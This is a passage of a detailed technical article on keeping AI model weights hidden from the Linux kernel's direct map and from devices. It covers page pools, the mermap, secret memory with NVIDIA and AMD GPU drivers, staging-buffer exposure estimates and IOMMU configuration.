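Jackman calls TLB flushing the biggest challenge in removing pages efficiently. *Direct Map Removal for guest_memfd* switched between including and omitting the flush, and version 4, from February 2025, omitted it "again". Skipping the flush saves time, but pages stay readable through old translations until these drop out of each core's TLB.

Jackman's remedy is to keep pools of free pages that are already hidden. When a program frees a hidden page, the page goes back to the pool without returning to the direct map. The next program that needs a hidden page can take it without a page-table edit or a flush.

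Rapoport suggested something similar in 2022, with an allocation flag called `__GFP_UNMAPPED`. LWN's *Leading items* reported at the time that Hocko and Mel Gorman objected to adding work to the kernel's page allocator, the code that hands out free pages, for a rare case. Hocko said users of that code "count every CPU cycle". They preferred a separate cache on top of the allocator, and Rapoport's 2023 version worked that way, removing 2 MB at a time from the direct map and handing out pieces.

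Jackman returned to the allocator because the goal had grown to include eventually hiding all user data. Most of the machine's memory would then have to come from the hidden pools, which a small separate cache could not supply. The same is true of a server that keeps hundreds of gigabytes of weights in hidden memory.

The allocator already sorts free memory into blocks, typically 2 MB each on x86. Each block has a "migratetype", which mainly records whether the kernel can move the pages in it. A hidden page may or may not be movable, so recording both properties in the migratetype would double the number of types. Jackman instead adds a "freetype", a migratetype plus flags, and uses the first flag to mark blocks that are missing from the direct map.

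Kernel code requests a hidden page by passing the ALLOC_UNMAPPED option. The allocator looks for a free page in a block with the flag. If there is none, it removes ordinary memory from the direct map and adds it to the pool. If it did this one 2 MB block at a time, hiding 140 GB would take about 66,800 flushes instead of 34.2 million. The kernel would still have to split 1 GB entries into 2 MB ones, but it would not have to split any 2 MB entries. Later allocations from the same pool would need no flushes.

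The kernel can also return a block to ordinary use, but it has to wipe the block first because it may contain leftover secrets. Version 3 of the patches added this step. For now the pools support only pages that the kernel cannot move. Jackman describes this restriction as a way to save space in the allocator's data structures, not as a limit of the design.

ALLOC_UNMAPPED was called `__GFP_UNMAPPED` until version 3. It became an ALLOC flag because there is little room for new GFP flags. ALLOC flags are internal to the memory-management code, whereas GFP flags are available throughout the kernel. In May 2026 Jackman still thought a GFP flag was the right concept, because being hidden is a property of the page and does not depend on what the kernel is doing when it allocates the page.

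### Zeroing a page that has no address

The kernel normally zeros a new page through the direct map before giving it to a program, but a page from the pool is already missing from that map.

The mermap gives such a page a temporary address in the current process's own part of the kernel's address space. Each core has its own 2 MB slice of that area. If the pool supplies physical page 0x12345, the kernel zeros it as follows:

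1. It stops the current task from moving to another core.
2. It takes the next unused address in this core's slice and enters page 0x12345 there in the page table.
3. It writes the zeros through that address.
4. It removes the page-table entry but does not flush the TLB.
5. It lets the task move between cores again.

Each new page gets the next address in a slice, which has room for 512 pages. When the addresses run out, the core flushes its own TLB and starts again from the beginning of the slice. On x86 it does not have to interrupt any other core to do this, which avoids most of the overhead of an ordinary flush.

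The mermap can be used for more than zeroing pages. Each core can hold three ordinary mappings at once, each covering one or more pages, plus a reserved single-page mapping that always succeeds. An early version helped reduce ASI's performance loss on file reads from 70% to 13%.

Skipping the flush in step 4 leaves a stale translation in the TLB. Ordinary kernel code will not use it, and the core flushes it before reusing the address. Other cores running the same process may also cache the translation, because they share the process's page tables. The process could exploit these stale translations with a transient-execution attack, but it would read only its own data as long as page 0x12345 still belongs to it.

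If the process frees page 0x12345 and the kernel gives it to another program, a stale translation could let the first process leak the new owner's data. Code that uses the mermap must therefore flush the area on every core before it frees the pages. One flush can cover many pages, so this should still add far less overhead than a flush for each page.

A developer could easily forget that flush, and Jackman told the May 2026 summit that this was not the best interface. According to LWN's *Leading items*, Liam Howlett suggested extending the kernel's lock checker to catch missing flushes. David Hildenbrand asked about marking the pages that still need a flush, but that would use a page flag, which are also scarce. In version 2, the allocator zeroed hidden pages itself, which left the flush to every caller. Version 3 moves the zeroing into the page-cache code, currently the only user.

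In a comment on Corbet's article, Jackman explained that arm64's rules for changing page tables will require a flush on all the process's cores even when the mermap reuses an address. Arm64 processors can broadcast a flush in hardware, so Jackman hoped these flushes would be less of a problem than on x86. Newer AMD processors can also broadcast flushes in hardware.

### The Firecracker timings

Jackman tested the pools and the mermap with Firecracker's performance tests, which measure how long it takes to fill a new guest's memory. Each of three kernels ran the test 30 times on an Intel Sapphire Rapids server. The first, the baseline, had the Firecracker team's patches for hiding guest memory, which remove and flush pages individually. The second added the pools and the mermap. The third was the baseline without the flush, which is unsafe but shows how fast the test could run if flushing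 took no time.

| Kernel | Mean | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.04 s | 1.02 s | 1.10 s |
| With pools and mermap | 313 ms | 299 ms | 343 ms |
| Baseline without flushes | 326 ms | 308 ms | 333 ms |

The pools and the mermap cut the time by 70%. With them, the kernel was slightly faster than the one that never flushed, a difference Jackman attributes to noise.

Without flushes, the baseline still removed pages from the direct map individually, splitting it in the process, but took less than a third of the time. Flushing therefore accounted for roughly 0.7 seconds of the baseline's 1.04. The remaining time covered editing and splitting the direct map, zeroing the pages and copying the data. This agrees with Rapoport's finding that splitting adds little overhead, although the test did not measure how the kernel performed afterwards.

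The figures in the July patches are from a table that Jackman had already published with the first version in February 2026, and the zeroing code has changed since then. Version 3 includes no new timings. It touches 51 files and adds about 2,800 lines. In the latest message found on the series, from 29 July, Jackman only corrects which earlier patches the series builds on.

The 70% saving does not mean that weights would load 70% faster, because the test did not read a model from disk or copy anything to a GPU, and either can take far longer than preparing the memory. Jackman's results also do not include the guest's size, so they do not give a time per gigabyte to apply to 140 GB. Some of the 30 runs may have reused pages that earlier runs had already hidden, whereas a newly started server has to fill its pool first.

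Firecracker also filled the memory differently from how a weight loader would. It wrote the data into the guest_memfd file with `write`, and a prototype patch used the mermap to carry out those writes. This resembles restoring a saved guest. A loader inside a guest would touch the memory itself and cause a page fault for each new page, and a loader that uses secret memory cannot call `write` on the file. For a loader that reuses a single 1 GB buffer, the flushes might add about a quarter of a second to the whole job, and removing them would make little difference.

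## Copying weights from disk through hidden memory to the GPU

A loader can keep weights in secret memory while it works on them, but reading them from disk and sending them to the GPU both tend to leave readable copies elsewhere. The 140 GB model from the earlier example is stored on disk as a checkpoint, the file that holds a trained model's weights. The loader is an ordinary process on the host, and the GPU is a separate card from NVIDIA or AMD.

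### From the disk into the process

The simplest loader calls `read` with a secret buffer as the destination, which leaves a copy of the weights in the page cache. If the machine has enough RAM, the load ends with 140 GB of weights in secret memory and another 140 GB in the page cache, where an attacker with a kernel read bug can still read them.

Many loaders instead map the file with `mmap` and use the page cache's pages directly, so none of the weights are in secret memory.

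A loader can limit how much of the file stays in the page cache by reading it in portions and calling `posix_fadvise` with POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED after each one, which asks the kernel to drop those pages. Since Linux 6.14, a program can also pass the RWF_DONTCACHE flag to `preadv2`, and on filesystems that support it the kernel drops the pages once it has copied them. Neither method wipes the freed pages, so the operator also has to boot with `init_on_free=1`, which makes the kernel zero pages when it frees them. Even then, a backup job or checksum tool that later reads the checkpoint will put it back in the page cache.

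Opening the file with O_DIRECT bypasses the page cache but requires the kernel to pin the destination, which it refuses to do for secret memory. To get around this, the loader can read each portion into an ordinary buffer, copy it into secret memory and wipe the buffer. This exposes one portion at a time, and the loader controls for how long. Calls such as `sendfile`, which move data between files inside the kernel, can't fill secret memory because Rapoport gave secret files no write operation.

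All these methods start from a file of readable weights, so some of them pass through ordinary memory. An encrypted checkpoint avoids this:

1. The operator encrypts the checkpoint in pieces of, say, 16 MB, each with a tag that reveals tampering.
2. The loader obtains the key and puts it in secret memory.
3. It reads one piece into an ordinary buffer by any of the methods above. The page cache and the buffer hold only ciphertext.
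4. It decrypts the piece into secret memory, then goes back to step 3 for the next one.

The process has to decrypt the weights itself, because Linux's disk encryption (dm-crypt) and file encryption (fscrypt) both run in the kernel and leave decrypted data in the page cache. They protect the weights if someone steals the disk, but an attacker with a kernel read bug can still read the decrypted copy.

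The key now needs as much protection as the weights, because anyone who has it can decrypt the file. A key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is 32 bytes long, the size of secret that memfd_secret was designed for. But programs easily make extra copies of it. An encryption library expands the key into 240 bytes of "round keys", the first 32 of which are the key itself, and normally keeps them in ordinary memory. The loader has to make the library put them in secret memory too. If the key arrives over the network, it also passes through the kernel's socket buffers, so the sender should encrypt it and the process should decrypt it.

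### From the process to the GPU

CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, copies data to the GPU differently depending on whether the source is pinned.

The GPU cannot safely fetch data from ordinary, or "pageable", memory by DMA. CUDA therefore first copies the data into a pinned buffer that it maintains, and the GPU fetches it from there, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cudaMemcpyAync with pageable memory overlap with kernal*.

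According to NVIDIA's *API synchronization behavior*, the copy function can return once the data is in CUDA's staging buffer, even if the GPU has not finished fetching it. The loader can then safely wipe its own buffer, but it has no direct way to wipe the staging buffer.

Pinned memory avoids the extra copy. A program can allocate a new pinned buffer with `cudaHostAlloc` or pin memory it already has with `cudaHostRegister`. CUDA tracks both kinds, so it can copy data from either directly to the GPU. According to NVIDIA's CUDA documentation, pinned memory gives much higher bandwidth than pageable memory, but programs should use it sparingly, for staging areas, because large amounts leave the rest of the system short of memory it can page out.

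`cudaHostAlloc` has an option to allocate "write-combined" memory, which some systems can transfer to the GPU faster but most processors read slowly. This suits a staging buffer, since the processor only writes to it. However, a kernel read bug would still expose the buffer's contents, only more slowly.

### NVIDIA: registration should fail

The ideal would be to call `cudaHostRegister` on a secret buffer, so that the GPU could fetch the weights from memory outside the direct map. NVIDIA's driver almost certainly rejects this. The relevant function is `os_lock_user_pages`, in NVIDIA's *os-mlock.c*, a file from the 2024 release 555.58.02 of its open-source kernel driver. For a secret buffer of 1 GB, it would do the following:

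1. The driver allocates a list with one 8-byte pointer for each page. With 262,144 pages, the list takes up 2 MB.
2. It calls the kernel's pinning function on the whole range. On x86, it requests a long-term pin.
3. The kernel finds that the mapping is secret memory and returns EFAULT.
4. The driver compares the number of pages it has pinned with the number it needs. Since it has too few, it releases any it did pin and returns an "invalid address" error.

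Because of the check in step 4, a single secret page in an otherwise ordinary buffer would make the whole registration fail.

Another function in the same file, `os_lookup_user_io_memory`, pins nothing and reads physical addresses straight from the process's page table. That would get around the ban, but the function rejects secret mappings. NVIDIA wrote it for device memory that a program has mapped, and `cudaHostRegister` has a flag for that case. The function accepts only mappings that the kernel has marked as device I/O or as raw physical memory, and Rapoport's code gives secret mappings neither mark. It also requires the pages to be next to each other in physical memory, which secret memory does not guarantee because the kernel allocates it one page at a time.

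The CUDA library is closed source, so the step from `cudaHostRegister` to `os_lock_user_pages` is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because `cudaHostRegister` pins a program's existing memory.

An ordinary copy from an unregistered secret buffer should work. If the CUDA library fills the staging buffer from within the process, as the forum answer suggests, it reads the weights through the process's own mapping. If the kernel driver copies them instead, it would have to use a user-access function, because pinning would fail.

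The staging buffer is almost certainly in the direct map, whether it comes from the kernel driver or from the process. Memory that the driver allocates stays in the direct map unless some code removes it, and the mainline kernel does not let loadable modules like NVIDIA's use the functions that remove it. If the CUDA library allocates ordinary process memory and pins it, that memory is also in the direct map. The library could not use secret memory because pinning it would fail.

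### AMD: registration might work

AMD's driver gets at a process's memory in a different way, and its code contains no obvious obstacle to secret memory. In the Linux 6.19 version, AMD (2014) does not call the kernel's pinning functions for this. It uses `hmm_range_fault`, part of the kernel code that Glisse (2013) wrote to let devices work with a process's memory. When a program registers a buffer, the compute part of the driver, *amdgpu amdkfd gpuvm.c*, begins the process:

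1. The driver records the buffer's address and signs up for notices about changes to the process's page tables.
2. It calls `hmm_range_fault` on up to 2 GB of the buffer at a time.
3. That function refuses mappings of device I/O, raw physical memory and memory the process is not allowed to read. A normal secret mapping is none of these.
4. It walks the process's page table and collects the physical page numbers. If a page does not exist yet, it triggers a page fault to create it.
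5. The driver builds a list of the pages and maps them for DMA, which gives the GPU addresses it can use.

The notices in step 1 take the place of a pin. Before the kernel moves or frees a page, the driver either waits for the GPU to finish with it or stops the process's work on the GPU. The kernel cannot move secret pages, but it frees them when the owner exits, and the notice should cut off the GPU's access first.

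The processor does not read the contents of a page in any of these steps, so the missing direct-map entry should not matter. If registration works, a loader could decrypt weights into secret memory and an AMD GPU could fetch them from there, without a readable staging copy in the direct map.

It would be risky to build a product on this, because a later kernel could add a check for secret memory to `hmm_range_fault` in a line or two, and the loader would stop working. The kernel's developers banned pinning so that kernel code would not encounter pages it could not read, and nothing in the code indicates that they meant to exempt `hmm_range_fault`. Recent patches leave the gap open. Roy's proposal for a shared marker for hidden pages would change eight files, but not the one containing `hmm_range_fault`. That same week, Kinsburskii (2026), in *mm/hmm*, reorganised how the function handles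 page faults so that it works more like page pinning, but added no check for secret memory.

Bounce buffers are another danger. When a device cannot reach a page, perhaps because the page's address is too high, the kernel copies the data to a buffer that the device can reach, reading the original through the direct map. On a secret page, that read would fault inside the kernel. Glisse's file includes newer functions for mapping pages for DMA, which reject devices that might need a bounce buffer. AMD's compute driver instead uses the kernel's general DMA functions, which can make the copy without notifying the driver. Current data-centre GPUs can normally address all of host memory, so this is mainly a concern in encrypted guests, where bounce buffers are routine.

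AMD's driver can also allocate host memory itself for the GPU to use, much as `cudaHostAlloc` does. That memory is in the direct map for the same reasons as NVIDIA's. When a program requests memory on a separate GPU card, the driver sets a flag to wipe it on release, but it doesn't do this for host memory. A loader should therefore overwrite a host buffer before freeing it.

### A test that would settle it

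No published test of either company's driver with secret memory appears to exist. The conclusions above come from documentation and source code, but a short program could check most of them:

1. Create a 4 MB secret buffer, which fits within the default limit on locked memory, and fill it with a random pattern. Fill an ordinary buffer of the same size with a different pattern.
2. Try to register each buffer, using `cudaHostRegister` on NVIDIA or its counterpart `hipHostRegister` on AMD, and record the result.
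3. Copy each buffer to the GPU, and have the GPU compute a checksum to confirm that the data arrived.
4. While the program is still running, search /proc/kcore as root for both patterns.
5. Check the kernel log for faults.

/proc/kcore reads memory through kernel addresses, so it cannot show the secret buffer itself. If the search finds the secret pattern, there must be another copy in the direct map. The ordinary buffer is a control, because a search that misses its pattern is broken. The search tool should store the patterns in a disguised form, for example with every bit inverted, or it will find its own copies.

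The source code and documentation suggest these results:

| Test | Registration | Does the search find the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buffer, either company | Succeeds | Yes |
| Secret buffer, NVIDIA | Fails | Not from this step |
| Secret buffer copied without registration, NVIDIA | Not attempted | Yes, in the staging buffer |
| Secret buffer, AMD | May succeed | No, if the GPU fetches it directly |

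If the data in the third-row test reached the GPU but the search found nothing, CUDA might be overwriting its staging buffer after use, or the search might have come too late. Repeating the copy in a loop during the search would help distinguish these explanations.

### How much the staging buffer exposes

Suppose the page cache holds only ciphertext, the process's buffer is secret, and the only readable weights in the direct map are in a 64 MiB staging buffer. This size is illustrative because NVIDIA's documentation does not give the size of CUDA's internal buffer. Suppose also that the weights reach the GPU at 50 GB/s, close to the limit of a current card's connection to the host.

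- 140 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 2.8 seconds for the whole transfer
- 140,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 2,086 buffers' worth of weights
- 2.8 s ÷ 2,086 ≈ 1.3 milliseconds for each one
- 67,108,864 ÷ 140,000,000,000 ≈ 0.05% of the weights in the buffer at once

A single snapshot of memory, such as a crash dump, gives an attacker 0.05% of the model. Loaders often use two buffers, filling one while the GPU reads the other. That doubles the exposed share to 0.1%, which is still too little to be a usable model.

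Every weight passes through the same 64 MiB buffer, so an attacker who knows where it is and can read it continuously, as fast as the loader fills it, gets the whole model in 2.8 seconds. A slower attacker gets only part of it. The table below shows the most an attacker could collect at different read speeds, assuming they never read the same weights twice. It also includes a slower load, limited by a disk that supplies 5 GB/s.

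| Attacker's reading speed | From staging, 2.8 s load | From staging, 28 s load | Time to read a full copy in the page cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte/s | 3 bytes | 28 bytes | 4,400 years |
| 8 MB/s | 22 MB (0.02%) | 224 MB (0.16%) | 4.9 hours |
| 4 GB/s | 11 GB (8%) | 112 GB (80%) | 35 s |
| 50 GB/s | All | All | 2.8 s |

The slowest speed is roughly that of the cloud attack by Hertogh and colleagues. The 8 MB/s row corresponds to a kernel read bug that returns 8 bytes per system call, at a million calls per second. A bug that returns a 4 KB page per call could reach about 4 GB/s at the same number of calls per second, and an attacker could exploit it on several cores at once.

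The 8 MB/s attacker can copy all the weights from the page cache in an afternoon. If the page-cache copy is removed, that attacker can get only 0.02% of the weights from the staging buffer and then has to wait for the next load. The fastest attackers lose very little by comparison, as long as they are ready when the load begins.

At 4 GB/s, an attacker can get as much as 8% of the model from each fast load, so 13 loads would be enough to get all of it if the attacker could pick a different part each time. If each load instead exposed a random 8%, 13 loads would expose about 66% of the model. An attacker who can crash the server can force more loads, because the server reloads the weights whenever it restarts.

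The last 64 MiB of weights also stays exposed after the transfer, because it remains in the staging buffer until something overwrites it, possibly for as long as the server runs. A loader that allocated the buffer can wipe it once the GPU has finished reading from it. If the buffer is CUDA's internal one, the loader could try copying zeros to the GPU by the same route. This would probably overwrite the weights, but NVIDIA does not document the buffer well enough to be sure.

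All of this assumes that the loader pins only a small buffer. Some programs pin the whole model to load it faster, and others permanently keep part of a model in pinned host memory because the model is too large for the GPU. An attacker can read those weights through the direct map for as long as they stay there.

On NVIDIA hardware, the weights have to pass through readable memory on their way to the GPU, whatever the loader does before that. A loader could therefore decrypt each piece directly into a pinned staging buffer without putting the weights in secret memory. This would expose the same 64 MiB at a time with one copy fewer. Secret memory would still be useful for the key, but it helps with the weights only if the loader has to keep more of them in host memory than it is sending at that moment, for instance to convert them to another number format or to keep a model ready for a quick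 reload.

### Straight from storage to the GPU

With NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, a drive can write file data straight into GPU memory by DMA. The processor sets up the transfer, but the weights never enter host RAM, so the direct map cannot expose them. The software can fall back to ordinary reads through host memory when the drive or filesystem does not support direct transfers, so the operator needs to check that the transfer is direct. If the operator turns the fallback off, the load fails instead.

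Direct transfers are hard to combine with an encrypted checkpoint, because the host cannot decrypt data it never handles. If the operator stores the weights unencrypted on the disk, root and anyone who steals the drive can read them. A self-encrypting drive protects against theft but not against root. The alternative is to keep the checkpoint encrypted and decrypt it on the GPU.

If the GPU decrypts the weights, it needs the key, which the loader usually sends through pinned host memory. This exposes only 32 bytes instead of 140 GB, but an attacker who reads the key can copy the encrypted file later, at any speed, and decrypt all the weights. The loader can reduce the risk by wiping the key from its staging buffer as soon as the GPU has it. Sending the key to the GPU over an encrypted channel would be better.

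Linux may eventually offer a more general way to do direct transfers. In May 2026, LWN's *Leading items* covered a proposed interface for reading and writing files with dma-bufs. It builds on io_uring, the kernel's system for queuing I/O requests. A dma-buf can refer to GPU memory, so the interface could let a drive write directly to that memory without software specific to one GPU maker.

### GPUs that share the processor's page tables

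On some machines the GPU can use a process's page tables, so a program can pass it an ordinary virtual address and the GPU will translate it to the physical page. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which connects a CPU and a GPU with a fast link, works this way.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, `cudaHostRegister` does not pin memory on these machines when the GPU is separate, and only fills in pages that do not exist yet. This could help with secret memory, because its pages have valid entries in the owner's page tables and the GPU would not need a pin to reach them. If the driver uses the pinning functions to create missing pages, that step would fail, so a loader should write to the whole buffer first. As with AMD's driver, this conclusion comes from documentation, not a test.

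On chips with the GPU built in, such as NVIDIA's Tegra series, `cudaHostRegister` does pin the memory, so it should reject a secret buffer. But according to the documentation, a program can skip registration and let the GPU read ordinary memory directly. This might work for secret memory too.

The direct map doesn't cover weights in the memory of a separate GPU card, but it can in these designs. On a Grace Hopper machine, GPU memory can appear to Linux as extra RAM. The kernel normally adds any RAM it manages to the direct map, so the weights could stay exposed for as long as the model is running. NVIDIA also offers a mode in which its driver manages that memory instead.

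AMD's code has a similar case. On some chips with a built-in GPU, the compute driver allocates host memory when asked for GPU memory, and it omits the flag that would wipe that memory on release. On such a machine, the weights may stay in host RAM, so hiding a staging buffer would achieve little if the kernel could still read their final location.

### Encrypted staging buffers

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation have a confidential-computing mode for use with encrypted guests. The GPU cannot read such a guest's private memory, so the driver puts the staging buffer in memory that the guest shares with the host. Since the host can read that memory too, the driver encrypts what goes into it:

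1. When the GPU starts up, the guest's driver checks that it is genuine and agrees on session keys with it.
2. For each portion of the weights, software in the guest encrypts the data with AES and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA and decrypts it into its own memory.

In this mode, the staging buffer only ever holds ciphertext, so an attacker on the host or one exploiting a kernel read bug inside the guest can't get readable weights from it, even by reading it continuously at 50 GB/s.

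But a read bug in the guest's own kernel would still return readable weights from the process's buffer, and from the page cache if the checkpoint was not encrypted.

Here secret memory has a much clearer use than on an ordinary NVIDIA machine. If the loader keeps its buffer in secret memory inside the guest and the driver encrypts the weights from that buffer, no readable weights need to appear in the guest's direct map. This works only if the encryption software reads the buffer through the process's own mapping. If it pins the buffer first, the copy will fail. Running the pattern search described above inside the guest would show whether a readable copy appears anywhere else.

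The session keys are another target because they have to be in the guest's memory. If they are in the direct map, an attacker with a kernel read bug could steal them, but would still have to capture the ciphertext as it passed through the staging buffer, with the same time limits as before. A stolen session key is therefore harder to exploit than a stolen checkpoint key, which decrypts a file that stays on disk.

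Newer hardware may make the encrypted buffer unnecessary. Recent Intel and AMD processors support a standard that lets a guest verify a device and then allow it to read private memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the link between them. The processor then doesn't have to spend time encrypting the weights. The GPU can fetch them from a pinned buffer in private memory, which the host still cannot read but the guest's kernel can. An attacker with a read bug inside the guest could therefore again read up to 64 MiB of the model at a time as it loads.

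## What devices can still read

Hiding a page changes only the processor's page tables, which devices do not use for DMA. The IOMMU determines whether a network card or GPU can read a hidden page, and following much of the published advice for GPU servers weakens or disables it. Hiding host pages does not protect weights once they are on the GPU, because the host can read the card's memory without going through those pages.

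### Why a missing entry does not stop DMA

Suppose physical page 0x12345 is secret memory holding part of a model. The data is still in RAM at physical address 0x12345000, and a network card can send a read request for that address over PCIe, the bus that connects cards to the processor. Unless something checks the request, the card gets the data.

The IOMMU does that check. According to *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a paper on leaks through this hardware, the IOMMU keeps recent translations in its own cache, the IOTLB. When the kernel revokes a device's access to a page, it therefore has to clear the IOTLB as well as the table entry.

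The same paper found no attack that got past an IOMMU through a flaw in the hardware alone. Earlier attacks relied on software bugs or poor configuration. For example, a malicious device could attack during startup, before the firmware had switched on the IOMMU. Another weak point is address translation services (ATS), a PCIe feature that lets a device mark its requests as already translated. The IOMMU then lets them through, so a malicious device can bypass the protection by falsely marking its requests.

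### Three ways to run an IOMMU

The Linux kernel's */linux/drivers/iommu/Kconfig*, a file of build options, defines three IOMMU modes. Pass-through gives devices unrestricted access to memory. Strict translation limits a device to pages that the kernel has mapped for DMA, and clears the IOTLB as soon as the kernel unmaps one. Lazy translation sets the same limit but clears the IOTLB in batches, so a device may be able to use a page for some time after the kernel unmaps it.

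| Mode | Can a device read a hidden page? | Can it read a staging buffer after release? |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off, or pass-through | Yes, at any address the device can express | Yes |
| Strict translation | Only if a driver has mapped the page for it | No, once the kernel has unmapped it |
| Lazy translation | As with strict, but also if the page was recently a DMA buffer | Yes, for a short time |

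Strict IOMMU translation normally protects secret memory from devices, because the ban on pinning keeps secret pages out of the IOMMU's tables. AMD's compute driver may be an exception, since it does not pin pages.

A staging buffer must be mapped while the GPU reads from it, and the mapping can last much longer than the transfer. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* advises keeping GPU memory pinned after a transfer because pinning it again can take milliseconds, and adds that communication libraries typically keep host memory pinned too. A network card may therefore have access to a buffer long after the loader has finished with it.

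In lazy mode, Linux on x86 normally clears the IOTLB within about 10 milliseconds, but a device reading at 50 GB/s could read a whole 64 MiB staging buffer in 1.3 milliseconds. If the loader wiped the buffer before releasing it, the device would at first read only zeros. However, the kernel can give those pages to another program straight away, even as secret memory, and the device could then read the new contents through the old translation.

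This risk is narrow. Robin Murphy, reviewing Li's *iommu/amd* in March 2026, wrote that lazy mode keeps nearly all of the IOMMU's protection. Strict mode adds protection only for memory that the same device was previously allowed to use.

Linux always uses strict mode for devices it considers untrusted, mainly those on external ports such as Thunderbolt. It also copies their data through bounce buffers so that they cannot read unrelated data in the same page. Linux normally trusts a GPU or network card inside a server.

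### What Linux does by default

As of December 2026, the kernel defaults to lazy translation on x86 and IBM's s390 mainframes, and to strict translation elsewhere, including arm64. Administrators can override the default at boot.

On x86 machines, the default matters only if the IOMMU is on. AMD machines usually have it on, but on Intel machines it depends on the distribution. In *Enable CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_DEFAULT_ON and CONFIG_INTEL_IOMMU_SCALABLE_MODE_DEFAULT_ON*, Righi asked Ubuntu to follow the mainline kernel in turning it on, but warned that some old machines with faulty firmware might not boot. Ubuntu lists the change as released for version 24.04 but not for 22.04. Red Hat's task to measure the effect on performance in RHEL 10 is listed as unresolved in Snitselaar's *What would be performance impact of enabling Intel IOMMU by default*.

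Li, a developer at Baidu, proposed making pass-through the default on AMD machines. Li argued that lazy mode slows networking and storage, that many manuals already recommend pass-through, and that Intel machines often run without an IOMMU. Murphy rejected the patch and suggested a more honest title, beginning "Silently make AMD systems less secure". He told Li to propose a change to the general x86 configuration instead of altering one driver.

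An administrator can check a running machine's IOMMU mode in the `type` files under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups`. Each file contains `identity` for pass-through, `DMA` for strict or `DMA-FQ` for lazy. If there are no groups, the kernel is not using an IOMMU.

### The usual advice for GPU servers

Most vendors' guides recommend pass-through, usually by adding `iommu=pt` to the kernel's boot options:

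- NVIDIA requires it for GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU. The alternative it gives is to disable the IOMMU.
- NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems*, part of the guide to its Triton model server, recommends it for performance.
- AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* recommends it for Instinct accelerators, AMD's data-centre GPUs, but advises against disabling the IOMMU altogether.
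- Intel (2026) recommends it for its 800 Series network cards.

This advice is reasonable for speed, but it removes the only barrier between a device and a hidden page. An operator who puts weights in secret memory and then follows these guides is protected from a kernel read bug but not from a network card with compromised firmware.

Pass-through may not always be necessary. AMD recommends translation for Radeon GPUs that exchange data directly with other devices, so direct transfers and translation can coexist on some hardware. NVIDIA has a stricter rule because, it says, every device must see the same physical addresses. But according to NVIDIA's change log, CUDA 8.0 added functions that map GPU pages into another device's address space, so the rule may be broader than some current systems need, which the operator would have to test.

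NVIDIA's Grace Hopper machines, by contrast, need pass-through mode turned off. CUDA programs there depend on ATS, which Linux does not enable on arm64 in pass-through mode, according to NVIDIA's *Platform-Dependent Workarounds*. SUSE's SLES 15 uses pass-through by default, which stops CUDA programs from working on these machines.

Virtual machines are less affected. When the host assigns a GPU to a guest, the IOMMU limits the GPU to that guest's memory, even if the host's own devices use pass-through mode. Those host devices, such as a network card, can still reach the guest's hidden pages. Encrypted guests are better protected because the processor prevents untrusted devices from reading their private memory unencrypted.

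### How the host reads GPU memory

A GPU card exposes parts of itself to the host as ranges of physical addresses, called BARs after the base address registers that set their positions. When the processor reads an address in a BAR, the request goes to the card instead of to RAM. On NVIDIA cards, one BAR maps the control registers, and another can map any part of the GPU's memory.

That second window can be smaller than the memory behind it. NVIDIA gives sizes from 256 MB on some older cards to 16 GB or more on others. A small window can still reach all of the memory because the driver can point it at different parts in turn.

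The host's firmware and kernel set where the windows appear, and the GPU driver controls what the memory window shows. Root on the host can control all three. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that on an ordinary machine, host administrators can freely read and change the registers and the GPU's memory. This includes data that a guest has put on a GPU assigned to it. Lockdown mode stops root's programs from mapping the windows directly, but the host's kernel can still use them.

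Secret memory and the guest_memfd patches have no effect here because a BAR is not RAM. The kernel reaches a BAR through separate mappings that the driver creates. A kernel read bug could probably use those mappings too, but it could read only the part of GPU memory that the BAR exposes at the time. The host doesn't need a BAR on the Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems that present GPU memory to Linux as ordinary memory.

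Other devices can also use the windows. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a kernel module that gives InfiniBand network cards direct read and write access to GPU memory. The driver typically maps this memory in 64 KB pieces, so sharing a small buffer can also expose adjacent memory. If the program frees the memory or exits, the driver signals the network card's driver to stop using it.

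The IOMMU may not check traffic between two cards on the same PCIe switch, because they can exchange data without involving the processor unless Access Control Services (ACS) sends their requests up to it for checking. ACS has to stay on for virtual machines, but NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, a guide for its multi-GPU communication library, tells operators to disable it on machines without them, because the detour slows transfers and can make them hang. On some systems this means turning off the IOMMU in the firmware settings. With ACS off, a compromised network card could try to read weights from a neighbouring GPU even if the kernel was set to strict translation.

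### What stays behind in GPU memory

The available evidence suggests that when a process ends, NVIDIA's driver prevents the next program from reading weights left in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver frees memory and found that it has the GPU overwrite the pages, normally with a copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data.

*GPUBreach* (2026) provides an independent test. The attack uses Rowhammer, a weakness that lets a program flip bits in nearby memory cells, to gain access to all of a GPU's memory. The researchers used it to steal encryption keys from another process on a workstation GPU. The pages that process had used contained only zeros afterwards, so they had to catch each key while it was in use. Each key was in use for less than a millisecond, while copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds.

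That time limit protects keys but not weights, which stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs. An attacker with the same access could therefore spend hours copying a model. Wiping freed memory helps only after the server has shut down or unloaded the model.

Even unloading a model may not erase its weights from GPU memory. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps GPU memory that a program has finished with for quick reuse. Because PyTorch does not return this memory to the driver, the driver does not wipe it. If a server replaces one model with another without restarting, parts of the old model can remain until the new one overwrites them.

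AMD's driver also requests a wipe when a program releases memory on a separate card, but apparently no one has published a test of this wipe comparable to *GPUBreach*.

### What GPU confidential computing blocks

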